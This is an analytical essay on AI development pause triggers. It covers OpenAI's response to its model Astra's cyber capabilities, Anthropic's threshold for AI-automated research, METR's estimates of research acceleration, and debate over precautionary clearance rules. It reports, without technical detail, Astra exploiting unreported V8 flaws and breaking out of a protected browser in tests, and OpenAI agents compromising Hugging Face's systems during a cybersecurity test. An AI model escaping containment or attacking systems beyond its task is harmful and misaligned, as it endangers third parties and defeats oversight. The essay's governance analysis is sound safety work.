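The evidence that settled the matter was mostly a few striking successes. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and took control of the computer. A single success of this kind shows that a model can do something, so evaluators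 can recognise the capability from a few observations, but they need many more to confirm 95 or 99 percent reliability.

The case shows how much acting early can disrupt research, but it is not an example of a false alarm, because the alarm turned out to be right. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release, a hold on the company's largest planned training run and "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some of this expense and disruption would have occurred anyway, because OpenAI began tightening its controls after its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test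 in July.

OpenAI's response was narrower than the 2025 framework might suggest. The framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while it strengthened the safeguards, then decided for itself that they were good enough. As noted in the LessWrong post, the framework never sets out what a Critical standard requires, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the company kept its commitment. A pause trigger needs a restart condition as clear as the trigger itself.

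### Anthropic's threshold and METR's report

According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly results from AI automating the research. Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

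The dispute over whether Anthropic had reached this threshold ran for most of 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had still not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

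On the same day, METR published the study of Anthropic described earlier, which estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The researchers had seen test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and had interviewed about 15 key staff. The findings thezvi quotes include a narrower estimate, based on benchmark scores alone, of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

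The proof rule would not have been met, because the lower end of the interval, 1.5, is below 2. With the same relative uncertainty, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2. The clearance rule would have been met, as it would for any estimate above about 1.4. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 40 percent, so anyone who thinks a late response is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless one should have acted.

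METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but they don't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's evidence easily meets that standard.

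The measured speed depends on choices that could determine whether it crosses the threshold. The benchmark estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the newest internal models, and thezvi notes that public models alone could support the view that the rate hadn't changed. AI was also already helping with some research in 2024 and 2025, so using that period as the baseline may understate the acceleration relative to research done without AI. But the policy calls for using the fastest sustained past rate as the baseline, which could be higher than METR's average.

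Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the report and the policy together and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

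These statements are consistent because the first is about one model and the second is a forecast, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on either. By using a forecast, Anthropic made the determination earlier than it would have by measuring current models, but still almost four months after the July models that METR thought might have qualified. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months used to, which is a long time to leave a question about safeguards open.

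In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them on the grounds that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means an acceleration rule administered by outsiders would need evaluators with confidential access and the authority to announce a finding without publishing the evidence behind it.

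The acceleration also came before agents reached the 95 or 99 percent reliability that such a trigger would require. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. A trigger that counted only unsupervised success on week-long tasks could have failed to fire while the pace of research doubled.

### The objection that precautionary rules act on ignorance

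The clearance rule can halt development without any evidence of danger. Taken literally, it would stop a developer that had never tested its agent on long tasks, even if the agent could barely complete short ones. Opponents can fairly object that the rule penalizes developers for lacking data, and that no developer can prove the absence of every dangerous capability.

Limiting where the rule applies partly answers this objection. OpenAI's framework requires evaluations only for systems that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. An agreement could likewise apply the clearance rule only to agents that had passed an earlier marker. Agents far below the level also need few tasks to clear. Ten tasks are enough to clear an agent with a 50 percent success rate about 95 percent of the time, and the developer is in the best position to supply them.

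Another reply is that the proof rule also sets a default when there is no data. It lets development continue, which has consequences just as a pause does. If the harm from continuing would be hard to reverse and a pause would not be, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer.

These replies are weaker for agents close to the level. Even with 59 tasks, the clearance rule would halt 62 percent of agents whose true rate is 90 percent, and a developer could spend more than a million dollars on testing and still not be cleared. The objection is also right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely. After 8 successes in 10, the clearance rule for 95 percent halts development, although the probability that the agent has reached the level may be as low as 1.5 percent. Halting only when that probability also passes the cost-based threshold would prevent the least reasonable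 halts. But it would reopen the argument over which prior to use, so some negotiators may prefer the cruder rule.

A fixed waiting period does not require proof that a model is dangerous. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Every such model would wait, so the delay to safe models would be known in advance. Fourteen days is about enough time to run and audit an existing task suite. Even 90 days would be too short to build 300 week-long tasks with human timings, so the suite would have to be built before the model was ready.

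Any extension would still depend on somebody's judgement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to restrain the officials who control it, and that complex rules would favour companies rich enough to help write them. The LessWrong post raises the opposite concern, that developers with large commercial interests judge their own thresholds. It notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Publishing the level, the bound and the cost ratio in advance would partly address both concerns, because the decision-maker would have less room to change the standard after seeing the results.
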